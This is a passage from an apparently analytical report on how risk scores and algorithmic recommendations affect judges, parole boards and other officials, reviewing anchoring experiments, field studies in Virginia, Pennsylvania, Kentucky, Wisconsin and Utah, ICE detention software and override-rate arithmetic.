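Vaccaro and Waldo ran two experiments with COMPAS, a commercial tool that many American courts use to rate a defendant's risk on a ten-point scale. In the first, 225 online workers read short profiles of 40 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. One group saw only the profiles, and 54.2 percent of its predictions were right. A second group also saw the COMPAS scores and got 51.0 percent right. A third saw the scores with a warning that they might overstate minority offenders' risk, and got 53.5 percent right. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. COMPAS alone was right 65 percent of the time.

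In Vaccaro and Waldo's second experiment, the score influenced people's ratings. They secretly lowered each displayed score by three points for one group and raised it by three for another, stopping at the ends of the scale. The low group rated the defendants 3.88 on average, and the high group rated the same defendants 5.96. Vaccaro and Waldo calculated an average anchoring index of 57 percent, close to the values that psychologists had found for other kinds of anchors.

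They interpret this as a cognitive bias, but the design can't establish that. The participants had no reason to suspect the scores, and anyone who thinks a tool is informative should move towards its score. The test would have been much stronger with a group that knew its scores were random. The experiment does show that wrong scores shift people's judgments towards them, which should worry a board with a faulty model whether or not the cause is a bias.

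Oddly, the workers moved far towards a better predictor without becoming more accurate. This may be because a rating can shift by a point or two without turning a "no" into a "yes". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. They also describe one by Green and Chen (2019) in which advice made people more accurate, though still less accurate than the algorithm alone.

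### Score first, or own judgement first

Asking people to make their own prediction before they see the score, the obvious remedy for anchoring, has made little difference in recidivism experiments with laypeople. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which 531 online workers each predicted whether 40 people sentenced in Pennsylvania would be rearrested. Some saw a risk tool's prediction at the outset, while others made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the tool's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports that this experiment detected no anchoring and no difference in performance, and that Green and Chen found only a marginal gain from asking for people's own predictions first.

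*Who Goes First?* tested 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, who examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI tool gave its confidence in each finding and displayed a red flag at 60 percent or higher. Eleven radiologists saw the tool's output from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional reading before seeing it and could then change their reading. The researchers judged everyone against the majority view of 10 to 13 experts who had labelled the images earlier.

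| Measure | AI output from the start | Own reading first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, all findings | 91% | 89% |
| Marked as present when the AI flagged it | 71% | 65% |
| Marked as present at 60–65% AI confidence (flag) | 48% | 40% |
| Marked as present at 55–59% AI confidence (no flag) | 20% | 25% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the least disputed findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
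| Accuracy on the least disputed findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Agreement among the radiologists (kappa, where 1 is perfect) | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The rows on either side of the 60 percent line are the most informative. Confidence scores of 59 and 61 percent carry almost the same information, so a radiologist responding only to that information should treat them alike. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that crossing the line raised the chance of marking a finding as present by 24 percentage points among radiologists who had the output from the start, and by 11 points among those who read the image first. Increases that large are hard to explain as a response to the information alone. The effect came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. For critical ones, the two groups marked 67 and 65 percent of the flagged findings, so people may rely on the machine less when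 more is at stake.

But the radiologists who read first hardly used the tool. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers and deferred to the AI in only about 5 percent of the cases where they disagreed with it, although its overall accuracy, 94 percent, was higher than theirs. In effect, they anchored on their own first answers. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. An order effect shows that at least one of the two groups is departing from rational updating, and here both may well have been.

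The experiment was small and used a 10 percent significance threshold instead of the usual 5 percent. The radiologists agreed with one another more when they all saw the same output at the start, but they were barely more accurate.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists weighed advice more evenly against their own judgement. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's figure, and gave the AI a weight of around 0.5, slightly less than they gave their own first estimate. They moved towards the AI's figure whether it would improve their answer or make it worse, and this pull seemed to grow under time pressure. A parole board with a long list of hearings would probably be affected in the same way.

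### Making people stop and think

Asking for a first judgement is one form of cognitive forcing, the psychologists' term for anything that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person reason. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three forms. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. The forcing designs made others choose first and then revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button if they wanted to see it. A control group had no AI.

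| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The bottom row is very clear evidence of automation bias. People working unaided got nearly half of these questions right, while people given an immediate suggestion almost always got them wrong. Forcing recovered much of the loss, but far from all of it. It did not improve performance overall, which implies that people in those designs also rejected more good suggestions. If the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, the averages for questions where it was right work out to roughly 67 percent correct with forcing and 72 percent without it.

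The value of forced reflection to a board therefore depends on which mistakes the board most wants to avoid. The three devices did about equally well, so a compulsory first judgement had no special advantage over a pause. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people gave worse ratings to the designs that protected them better from the AI's errors, so commissioners might dislike such a design.

The size of the effect may not carry over to settings such as parole hearings, because the participants were counting carbohydrates and had no professional reputation or legal duty at stake.

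### Language models as subjects

Researchers have repeated the classic anchoring tests on language models. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) tested six small, older models and found that higher anchors generally produced higher estimates. The median shift was about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 in the wheel experiment, though the two experiments used different questions and methods. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B. The model's median anchoring index was exactly zero on general-knowledge questions it could already answer correctly, but between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities, where it more or less returned the anchor. The index for humans is about 0.49.

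Repeating the only available number may be reasonable when you know nothing else. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* acknowledges that separating bias from sensible use of a signal would take questions that the model partly knows the answer to. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) comes closer to separating the two by varying the description of the anchor's source, to test whether models respond more to a source that sounds informative. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) created 2,430 versions of the same test by combining nine models with different prompts, anchors, questions and ways of handling outliers, to demonstrate that small choices in the set-up could lead researchers to conflicting conclusions about whether models anchor at all. None of these studies is a good guide to what a commissioner would do, because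 people usually know something about a case but not everything.

### Judges in Virginia

The best-studied field case is Virginia, which added risk scores to its voluntary sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. The legislature had lengthened sentences for violent crime and wanted to free prison space by diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. A worksheet scored people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences, and those below a cut-off got a tick in a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". Judges who wanted the score had to turn to a later page, which gave a ranking but no probability. Virginia therefore tested a score combined with a recommended action, which can have its own effect.

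Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants who scored just above the cut-off with those just below it. The two groups were much alike except for the worksheet's recommendation, so a sudden difference in their sentences should be a response to it. Defendants just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. Further from the cut-off, the tool seems to have lengthened sentences by about 10 percent for the riskiest fifth of defendants and shortened them by about 7 percent for the least risky fifth. Still, judges diverted only 44 percent of the defendants whom the worksheet recommended for diversion.

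Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change. The tick could only recommend leniency, so if it helped the people who got it, judges must have become harsher towards those who did not, apparently because they treated an empty box as a warning. Reconvictions within three years rose by about one percentage point, and Stevenson and Doleac conclude that there is no robust evidence of a decrease. In the published version (2024), they found no detectable gain in public safety or incarceration rates.

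One reason is that crime is hard to predict. Even a purpose-built model explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending. Another is that judges had other aims, such as leniency towards the young. They also appeared to use the scores less over time, the opposite of what one would expect from growing automation bias.

Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the top of the recommended range, yet after its introduction people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated and their sentences were about 24 percent shorter. The score gave no probability of reoffending, so judges probably didn't learn from it that these offenders were safer than they had thought. Several judges instead told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score works as a second opinion they can point to if a released person commits another crime. That would be a fourth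 reason for moving towards a number, besides updating, anchoring and automation bias, and laboratory experiments with anonymous online workers are unlikely to detect it.

### The Pennsylvania parole board

Pennsylvania's board is the real institution most like Carter's. In 2012 its members began receiving one of three forecasts for each prisoner: an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for another crime, or no arrest. Each forecast came with a reliability rating of low, medium or high, but no recommended action.

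During the changeover, some forecasts were not ready in time for the hearing. Berk (2016), in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*, used these delays as a rough substitute for random assignment. Among 14,283 prisoners at their first parole hearing, the board released 62 percent without a forecast and 58 percent with one. The groups were similar in most respects, but staff had prioritized forecasts for prisoners convicted of violent crimes, who made up 54 percent of those with forecasts and 34 percent of the rest. Berk therefore analysed violent and nonviolent prisoners separately and found much the same pattern of releases with and without forecasts.

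Release rates did differ in a few groups. Among prisoners with nonviolent convictions and a highly reliable forecast of violence, the board released 54 percent without the forecast and 39 percent with it. Among prisoners with violent convictions, a highly reliable forecast of violence made almost no difference (40 and 41 percent). When the forecast was moderately reliable, the board released 61 percent of them without it and 43 percent with it. It would be odd for members to respond more to the less reliable forecast, so some of these differences may be chance.

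Berk suggests that the board already had much of the same information from older risk tools. Berk used a statistical model of the board's behaviour to project what it would have decided with forecasts in the cases that lacked them. The model projected the opposite decision in 17 percent of the releases and 48 percent of the denials, or about 29 percent of all cases. But its usual error rate in predicting the board's decisions was about 30 percent, so these reversals could all be prediction errors. Berk warns against taking the figures literally.

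The results for crime look much better. Comparing prisoners released before and after the forecasts became routine, Berk estimates that, relative to no arrest, the odds of an arrest for a nonviolent crime fell by 19 percent and for a violent crime by 34 percent. As a share of released prisoners, nonviolent arrests fell from roughly 31 to 27 percent and violent ones from about 3.3 to 2.3 percent.

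It is hard to see how such small changes in the board's decisions could have done this. Berk raises the problem and points out that the arrest data cover a longer period, in which members may have learned to use the forecasts. But the later period had no comparison group, and a change in parole supervision or policing at about the same time would look the same in the data. The result calls for caution because the apparent benefit is larger than in Virginia, even though there is weaker evidence that the forecasts influenced the board.

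Other field evidence points to modest effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the first randomised trial of a risk tool with real judges. Judges with the tool followed its recommendations 70 percent of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without it.

### Anchoring on one purpose of punishment

A score can also influence which aim of sentencing a judge focuses on, an effect Donohue calls "philosophy anchoring". A precise-looking estimate of the risk of reoffending draws the judge's attention to incapacitation (keeping dangerous people off the streets) and away from desert, deterrence and rehabilitation, for which the judge has no number. Donohue considers this a greater threat than "starting-point anchoring", which simpler sentencing tools already caused. An accurate model would not remove the problem, because the judge would still be anchoring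 on only one aim.

Evidence from Virginia suggests that judges gave the risk score some weight but did not simply follow it. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more previous incarcerations added nine. Yet courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they regard young people as less culpable. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had fully complied with the score, the incarceration rate of defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences by 53 percent. The actual increases were 4 percentage points and 12 percent.

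The judges mostly held on to their other purposes, but the score moved them about a quarter of the way, and some young people went to prison as a result. How much this matters depends on the decision. Where the law makes future danger the main question, as in California parole hearings, a score that estimates danger is at least relevant to that question.

### When the anchor is everyone else's decision

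Donohue would prefer tools that tell judges how their colleagues decided similar cases, and why. A model that predicts decisions does part of this. It doesn't tie judges to a single purpose, since past decisions reflect all the purposes judges had in mind. But it has a different weakness, which Poama, in *AI-assisted Penal Sentencing*, calls epistemic free-riding.

The case for following the crowd rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, which requires independent votes. Poama grants that a model of past decisions may seem to satisfy the theorem at the start. A judge who believes this has a good reason to move towards the typical decision, since many independent judges are more likely to be right than one. But every other judge has the same reason. Once they all act on it, their decisions are no longer independent, and the typical decision no longer reflects each judge's own thinking. In a 2024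 seminar, Poama distinguished this free-riding from automation bias and complacency and argued that it is harder to address, because the judge is acting on a sound argument and telling them to take more care isn't enough.

Retraining makes the problem worse. Carter's vote model gives a 70 percent chance of a grant in cases like his, based on votes that commissioners cast on their own. Now suppose they see this figure, and that in half of the votes the commissioner simply goes along with the majority and grants. In the other half, commissioners think for themselves and grant 70 percent of the time, as before. The next set of votes contains:

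½ × 100% + ½ × 70% = 85% grants

After the board retrains the model on these votes, the model's score is 85 percent. The consensus looks stronger, although nobody's opinion of such cases has changed. Retraining also widens small differences between close cases in the same way. If independent commissioners would grant two types of case 52 and 48 percent of the time, those types would score 76 and 24 percent after retraining.

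Then suppose new research persuades the commissioners that prisoners like Carter are more dangerous than they had believed, so that those who think for themselves now grant only 40 percent of the time. The model still predicts a grant, so half of the votes still follow it:

½ × 100% + ½ × 40% = 70% grants

After retraining, the model's output is 70 percent, the same as at the beginning. It will stay there because 70 percent is still a majority and half of the votes will still follow the score. Most commissioners would deny parole if they judged the case themselves, but the board cannot learn this from its own records.

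The board can prevent this by keeping some votes free of the model's influence. It could hide the figure in a random tenth of cases and retrain only on those, or have commissioners seal their votes before they see it. In the example, commissioners would grant about 40 percent of the hidden cases, and the model's prediction would change after retraining. The drawback is a smaller training set, which is a problem for unusual types of case.

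It is uncertain whether judges would free-ride this much. The veterinary radiologists agreed with one another more when they all saw the same output first, which fits the worry about independence, but Virginia's judges relied on their tool less over time. Neither group was using a model of its colleagues' decisions. Advice that amounts to "most of your colleagues would grant this" may be harder to resist than a risk score, or it may cause more resentment.

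Because of the selective labels problem, models that predict outcomes can also learn from data that their own ratings have shaped. If commissioners deny parole to everyone the model rates as dangerous, the next version of the model has no new evidence to correct a rating that was too high.

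## Recommended actions, defaults and the duty to give reasons

A commissioner who reads that Carter has a 22 percent chance of arrest still has to decide whether 22 percent is too high. If the system adds "release recommended", the board has already answered that question by choosing the cut-off. The commissioner can disagree, but the records will then show an override, which a supervisor can count and a reporter can find. So a recommendation can change decisions even when it adds no information to the score.

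Most institutions introduce scores and recommendations together, and researchers then can't tell which of the two changed the decisions. Kentucky introduced them separately.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. From March 2011 to June 2013 it used a single checklist to estimate the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. A pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, added up the points and described the case to a judge by phone within 24 hours of booking. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to get out of jail. Albright calls a decision not to require money "lenient bail".

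*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist's twelve questions. A defendant with another case pending (7 points), a missed court date (2), earlier misdemeanour convictions (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) has 13 points, which is moderate risk. If the officer can't verify the defendant's means of support, the total is 14, which is high risk. Judges heard only the risk level.

From 8 June 2011, the new law recommended lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The checklist stayed the same. Albright used two designs to estimate the effect on about 131,000 cases. The law also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which would have changed the mix of defendants, so Albright left those offences out.

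The first design uses differences-in-differences to compare the change in low- and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk cases. If something other than the law had made judges more lenient that summer, high-risk defendants should have benefited too, but their rate of lenient bail did not rise in the same way. For low- and moderate-risk defendants, the law raised the rate by 15 percentage points from a base of 31 percent, an increase of about half. The rate rose at every risk score from 0 to 13. It rose by 14.8 percentage points from a base of 60 percent for defendants who scored 0, and by 10.1 percentage points from a base of 18 percent for those who scored 13, just under the cut-off.

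The second design looks only at the boundary between 13 and 14 points. After the law, defendants just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above. The recommendation can't account for all of that gap, because the risk label also changes at the boundary, and defendants just above it are more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points. Only 16 percent of defendants with 14 points got lenient bail, so this is an increase of about 40 percent.

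Even this figure may include some effect of the risk label. Before the law, officers could leave the risk level out of the phone call, and afterwards they had to mention it. Some judges may therefore have been reacting to a level they had not previously heard. To find out how common this was, Albright turned to the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in lenient bail there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. If the label had its full effect only when judges heard it, they were using it in 7.9/9.9, or about 80 percent, of cases before the law. At the boundary between 13 and 14, then, the law added the label's effect in the other 20 percent of cases:

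recommendation effect = 6.2 − 0.20 × label effect

The label effect at that boundary is unknown, but it is at most 8.1 points, because 80 percent of it can't exceed the earlier gap of 6.5 points. The recommendation effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is the 30 to 40 percent that Albright attributes to the recommendation.

This range is less certain than it looks. Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, with few high-risk cases, so the earlier gaps are imprecise. The 80 percent figure is a ratio of two estimates whose difference was not statistically significant. Albright's simpler check, of people arrested for misdemeanours who had no points, is more convincing. Judges could already see that these defendants were low risk, so hearing the label should not have mattered, but their rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from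 66 percent.

### Sharing the blame

Kentucky's judges could hear the risk level before the law, and the recommendation was a fixed consequence of it, so a judge who wanted only information about the defendant would have had no reason to decide differently. Albright therefore favours the explanation that the recommendation reduced the judge's liability. A judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have behaved well. After June 2011, a judge whose lenient decision went wrong could point out that the legislature had recommended it.

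The cut-off in Carter's case was *D* / (*D* + *R*). Suppose *D* and *R* now measure the trouble that a needless denial and an arrest cause the commissioner, rather than the harm they do. With *D* at 1 and *R* at 3, the cut-off is 25 percent. If a recommendation to release removes a third of the blame for an arrest, *R* falls to 2 and the cut-off rises to 33 percent. A commissioner who puts Carter's risk at 30 percent, whether or not there is a recommendation, would deny release without one and grant it with one.

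Blame can also push the other way. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model decision makers who face an extra personal penalty when they depart from a recommendation and turn out to be wrong. Albright quotes a school therapist who felt this pressure from a suicide-risk tool: "you're just going to let them go?" If releasing Carter against a recommendation to deny would double the blame for an arrest, *R* becomes 6.

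| What the commissioner sees | Blame for an arrest after release (needless denial = 1) | Releases anyone with a risk below |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 3 | 25% |
| "Release", which removes a third of the blame | 2 | 33% |
| "Deny", which doubles the blame | 6 | 14% |

McLaughlin and Spiess show that the extra penalty makes people follow recommendations too often and make too little use of their private information. Suppose Lowe learns something in the hearing that lowers Carter's risk to 20 percent. Lowe should release him under the board's 25 percent standard, but will instead follow the recommendation to deny release.

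Better design can reduce this problem but not remove it. If people are afraid to override a recommendation to deny release, the system should recommend release instead in some close cases. McLaughlin and Spiess also suggest letting the system output "don't know" when it is least certain. The commissioner then learns that the risk is somewhere in the middle and can use what came out in the hearing without fear of contradicting a recommendation. The same reasoning can justify hiding a score in borderline cases, because people tend to treat a score as a recommendation even when none is given.

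This argument assumes that the institution and the decision maker would weigh the two mistakes the same way without a recommendation. In Kentucky they apparently did not, since the legislature wanted fewer people in jail and the judges had been far stricter than its cut-off. As Albright also points out, if a judge worries too much about arrests because they attract publicity, a recommendation that takes away some of the blame may bring the judge closer to the right decision. So before a board can call extra compliance a distortion, it has to decide whether its own weights are better than its commissioners'.

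Albright's results count against the information explanation more strongly than they support the liability one. Judges may have changed their decisions because they felt obliged to respect the legislature's wishes, or because agreeing was quicker than giving a reason on the phone. They may also have learned something from the law about what the public would tolerate, rather than about the defendant. The data show what the judges did but not why they did it. Comparing judges who soon have to face voters with judges who don't could help test the liability explanation. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* argues that the politics of winning and keeping judicial office is an obstacle to reforms of this kind.

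### What happened later in Kentucky

Stevenson's earlier study of the 2011 law, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, used more than a million cases and reached a less encouraging conclusion. The law changed bail decisions considerably but raised the number of people released before trial only slightly. Bail decisions and releases can differ because some defendants pay their bail and go home anyway. Missed court dates and pretrial crime went up. Racial disparities in detention did not change once Stevenson allowed for regional differences in trends.

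The changes also faded as judges returned to their old habits. This is consistent with Albright's 15 points, which is an average over roughly two years, but it raises a problem for the liability explanation, because the law was still in force and judges could have kept citing it. Perhaps they found that it protected them less than they had hoped, or perhaps much of their first response was to the law's novelty. Virginia's judges also appeared to use their risk scores less over time. A board that tests a recommendation for six months may therefore overestimate its lasting effect.

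### Two randomised trials

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and eight or nine facts about criminal history to rate the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A separate local formula turned these ratings into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying. The judge received the PSA in randomly selected cases.

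*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,891 cases. The researchers could calculate the recommendation in every case, so they could check whether the judge agreed with it even when the judge had not seen it. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1 percent of cases without the PSA and 24.5 percent with it. The judge therefore agreed with about three in four of the visible recommendations, but seeing them raised the rate of agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The share of defendants who got a signature bond was almost the same in both groups (74.8 and 74.4 percent), so the tool mainly changed who got one rather than how many did.

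The judge's decisions did not become more accurate. Randomisation let the researchers establish this despite the selective labels problem. In a hypothetical example, each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom 800 would behave well if released. Without the tool, the judge releases 500 of those 800, along with 100 people who go on to offend. With the tool, the judge releases 520 of the 800 and 80 people who offend. The judge has then been too strict with 300 people in the first group and 280 in the second. The researchers don't know the figure of 800, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so the difference is about 20 whatever the figure is. The method also requires that defendants not know whether the judge saw the tool, because knowing might change how they behave.

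In the real data, the judge made wrong decisions at the same rate with the recommendation as without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimate that following the PSA every time would have led to more mistakes than the judge made, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who would have behaved well. A large language model of the time also did worse than the judge.

An earlier analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions. It found some suggestive evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men it rated as risky, but no sign of a substantial effect on racial differences.

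A second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, covered 9,855 cases. Judges made their first bail decision from the papers, without a hearing, so they had less private information than Lowe and Marsh would. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report in *Triage Score* that the judges were much harsher than the tool. Judges set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7 percent of all cases where they did not see the PSA, and in 46.1 percent of all cases where they did. They released someone against the recommendation in only about 5 percent of cases in either group. The share of defendants released without cash bail was 18.3 percent without the PSA and 23.6 percent with it.

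Seeing the tool's scores and recommendation reduced disagreement with it by about 6 percentage points both in Dane County, where the judge was more lenient than the tool, and in Utah, where the judges were harsher. Judges in both trials got either the scores and recommendation together or neither, so the trials can't show how much the recommendation contributed. The trials may also understate the combined effect, because the same judges decided cases with and without the tool and might have learned what it tends to recommend and applied that when they didn't have it. Even so, 6 points is less than half of the 15-point effect in Kentucky, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Kentucky's effect may be larger partly because a legislature was making the recommendation.

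Imai and colleagues have a more basic objection to recommendations based on a risk score. The score estimates what will happen if the judge does nothing, but a judge also needs to know what cash bail would change. They sort defendants into four types: those who would stay out of trouble either way, those whom bail would prevent from offending, those who would offend only if the judge imposed bail, and those who would offend regardless. Two defendants with a 22 percent risk may be of different types. A rule with a single cut-off will recommend the same action for both, although bail may prevent a crime in one case and do nothing useful in the other.

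### Taking a recommendation away

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed its recommendations in the opposite direction from Kentucky. Its software rated immigrants' flight risk and danger, and could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. On 5 June 2017, ICE removed release as a possible recommendation. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and after that date and found that the release rate fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent.

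Officers could still release people. If they had treated the software as only one source of information, they should have noticed that it now recommended detention for nearly everyone and overridden it much more often. They overrode it only slightly more often, and when they did order a release, their supervisors became more likely to reverse it.

The result does not isolate the effect of the recommendation, because ICE also changed the flight-risk scores on the same day, and the software began referring cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. It now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Some officers may have detained people because the scores looked worse, and some cases that would once have gone to a supervisor for a fresh decision now came with a recommendation to detain. Hausman acknowledges that the effects of the scores and the recommendations cannot be separated.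 The study is good evidence that ICE could make its policy harsher by editing its software, but weaker evidence about which edit had that effect.

Errors in calculating a recommendation offer another way to isolate its effect. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) found cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence recommended by the guidelines, making it too high or too low. As Albright describes the study, they compared cases with the same characteristics and found that the mistaken recommendations changed the sentences. The crime and criminal record were the same whether or not the calculation was right, so the difference must have come from the recommended figure. This design doesn't separate the effects of blame and anchoring, since either could lead a judge to follow a wrong number. It does show that a board should check its calculations even if its recommendations are only advisory.

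### Reasons, paperwork and supervisors

An institution can make its recommendation the default by asking anyone who departs from it to take an extra step. The step might be saying a phrase on the phone, as in Kentucky, writing an explanation, or getting a supervisor's approval. Decision makers face this extra work every time they depart from the recommendation, whereas blame comes only if the case goes wrong.

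In Carter's case, suppose again that needless imprisonment counts as 1 and an arrest as 3, and that the commissioner dislikes writing an explanation for departing from the recommendation enough to count it as 0.2. The commissioner will now release against a recommendation to deny only if the risk is below 20 percent, and will deny against a recommendation to release only if it is above 30 percent. Between those figures, the commissioner will follow the recommendation, whichever it is. A longer form would widen this range. If the board required an equally long explanation for every decision, following the recommendation would take as much writing as departing from it, and the range would disappear.

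The band contains the cases where the commissioner has no strong view, so little is lost if the recommendation is slightly worse than the commissioner's judgement. However, the duty to explain does nothing to stop commissioners who are confident and wrong, because they will write the explanation.

Some evidence from policing suggests that paperwork discourages mainly weak decisions. Mummolo, whose work Hausman summarises, found that when New York's police department required more documentation for street stops, officers made fewer of them and their searches turned up contraband more often. They had apparently given up the stops that were hardest to justify. But the officers were explaining an action, not a disagreement with a computer, and a search quickly shows whether the officer was right. A parole board may wait years to find out whether its decision was right, and it never finds out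 if it keeps the prisoner inside.

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool selects migrants and recommends action on their cases, and officials can accept its recommendations more easily than they can reject them. Training materials mention recommendations about deportation, bail conditions and the scheme that lets EU citizens stay in Britain. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests, officials have to write an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it, and they have less time to reverse an acceptance than a rejection. Officials with a backlog therefore have a reason to accept, and a hasty acceptance is harder to undo.

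According to a document from the ICO, the UK's information regulator, the Home Office says that IPIC only makes recommendations, that a member of staff considers each one, and that there are no targets for acceptance or rejection. Both descriptions can be accurate, because staff may be free to reject a recommendation and still find it more trouble than accepting. In August 2025, Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* asked the regulator to examine IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses to review electronic monitoring. The documents that Privacy International describes show how IPIC works, but not that officials approve its recommendations without thinking. The Home Office could test whether they do by also requiring explanations for acceptances in a random sample of cases and seeing whether the acceptance rate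 falls.

Review by a supervisor is a stronger check, because the supervisor can overrule a departure from the recommendation. After June 2017, ICE officers who wanted to release someone faced a greater chance of being overruled. Officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, and Hausman knows of no court where judges have followed recommendations so closely. One likely reason is that officers, unlike judges, answer to supervisors. The same written rules may therefore leave judges considerable discretion but junior staff very little.

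### Departures in one direction

An institution can also allow overrides in one direction only. A parole board especially worried about new crimes might let commissioners deny parole when the model recommends release, but require them to follow a recommendation to deny it.

Such a rule changes the total number of releases even if the commissioners have no bias. Suppose the model recommends release for 60 prisoners out of 100, and the commissioners would reverse 10 recommendations of each kind. They release 60 people if they can reverse both kinds, but 50 if they can only change release to denial. The rule also lets the board use what commissioners learn in hearings only when it counts against release, so a prisoner whose file looks bad can gain nothing by impressing them. If the board wants the protection of a one-way rule without the extra denials, it has to raise the model's cut-off so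 that the model recommends more releases.

ICE came close to such a rule in practice without writing one. Before the 2017 change, according to Hausman, officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time. The software's advice to release carried much less weight than its advice to detain, which was nearly binding. Removing the release recommendations still cut releases by half, perhaps because an officer who agreed with one had been able to cite it to a supervisor.

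A recommendation that applies in one direction can also have effects in the other, as both of Virginia's tools apparently did.

### Reading a departure rate

Institutions often report override rates as a sign of how much staff rely on a tool. The next table is based on counts and shares from the two PSA trials and on figures from Hausman, who cites Stevenson and Doleac for the Virginia rates.

| Setting | Recommendation lenient, decision harsher | Recommendation harsh, decision more lenient |
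|---|---|---|
| Dane County, recommendation hidden from the judge | 15% | 57% |
| Dane County, recommendation shown | 11% | 48% |
| Utah, recommendation hidden from the judge | 80% | 15% |
| Utah, recommendation shown | 72% | 16% |
| Virginia, alternatives to jail or prison | 57% | 27% |
| ICE, before June 2017 | Well over half | Almost none |

The rows with hidden recommendations give a baseline that most institutions lack. In Dane County, the judge departed from 48 percent of the tool's harsher recommendations when they were shown and 57 percent when they were hidden, so the 48 percent is not a measure of open defiance. Similarly, high agreement doesn't show that judges are following the tool. Utah's judges made decisions that matched about 84 percent of the harsher recommendations they saw and about 85 percent of those they didn't see.

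The rates also depend on where the institution sets its cut-off. Dane County and Utah used the same PSA scores but different formulas for turning them into recommendations. If Utah had chosen a stricter formula, its judges would have "overridden" fewer recommendations to release while making the same decisions.

ICE's override rate was nearly 22 percent in the software's first year and fell to 7.6 percent after the agency changed the algorithm in 2014, according to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. The officers may have come to trust the software more, or ICE may have adjusted it to recommend what they were already doing. Neither rate shows whether the overrides corrected the tool's mistakes or added new ones. Finding out would require evidence about what happened to the people concerned.

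## Whether overrides add information or error

When there are only two options, an override either corrects a wrong recommendation or replaces a right one with a mistake. If mistakes in either direction are equally harmful, overriding helps only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong.

Suppose a model is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and commissioners override it in 200. The result depends on how many of those 200 recommendations were wrong:

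| Overridden recommendations that were wrong | Mistakes corrected | New mistakes | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (cases picked by lot) | 40 | 160 | 68% |
| 45% | 90 | 110 | 78% |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 80% |
| 60% | 120 | 80 | 84% |

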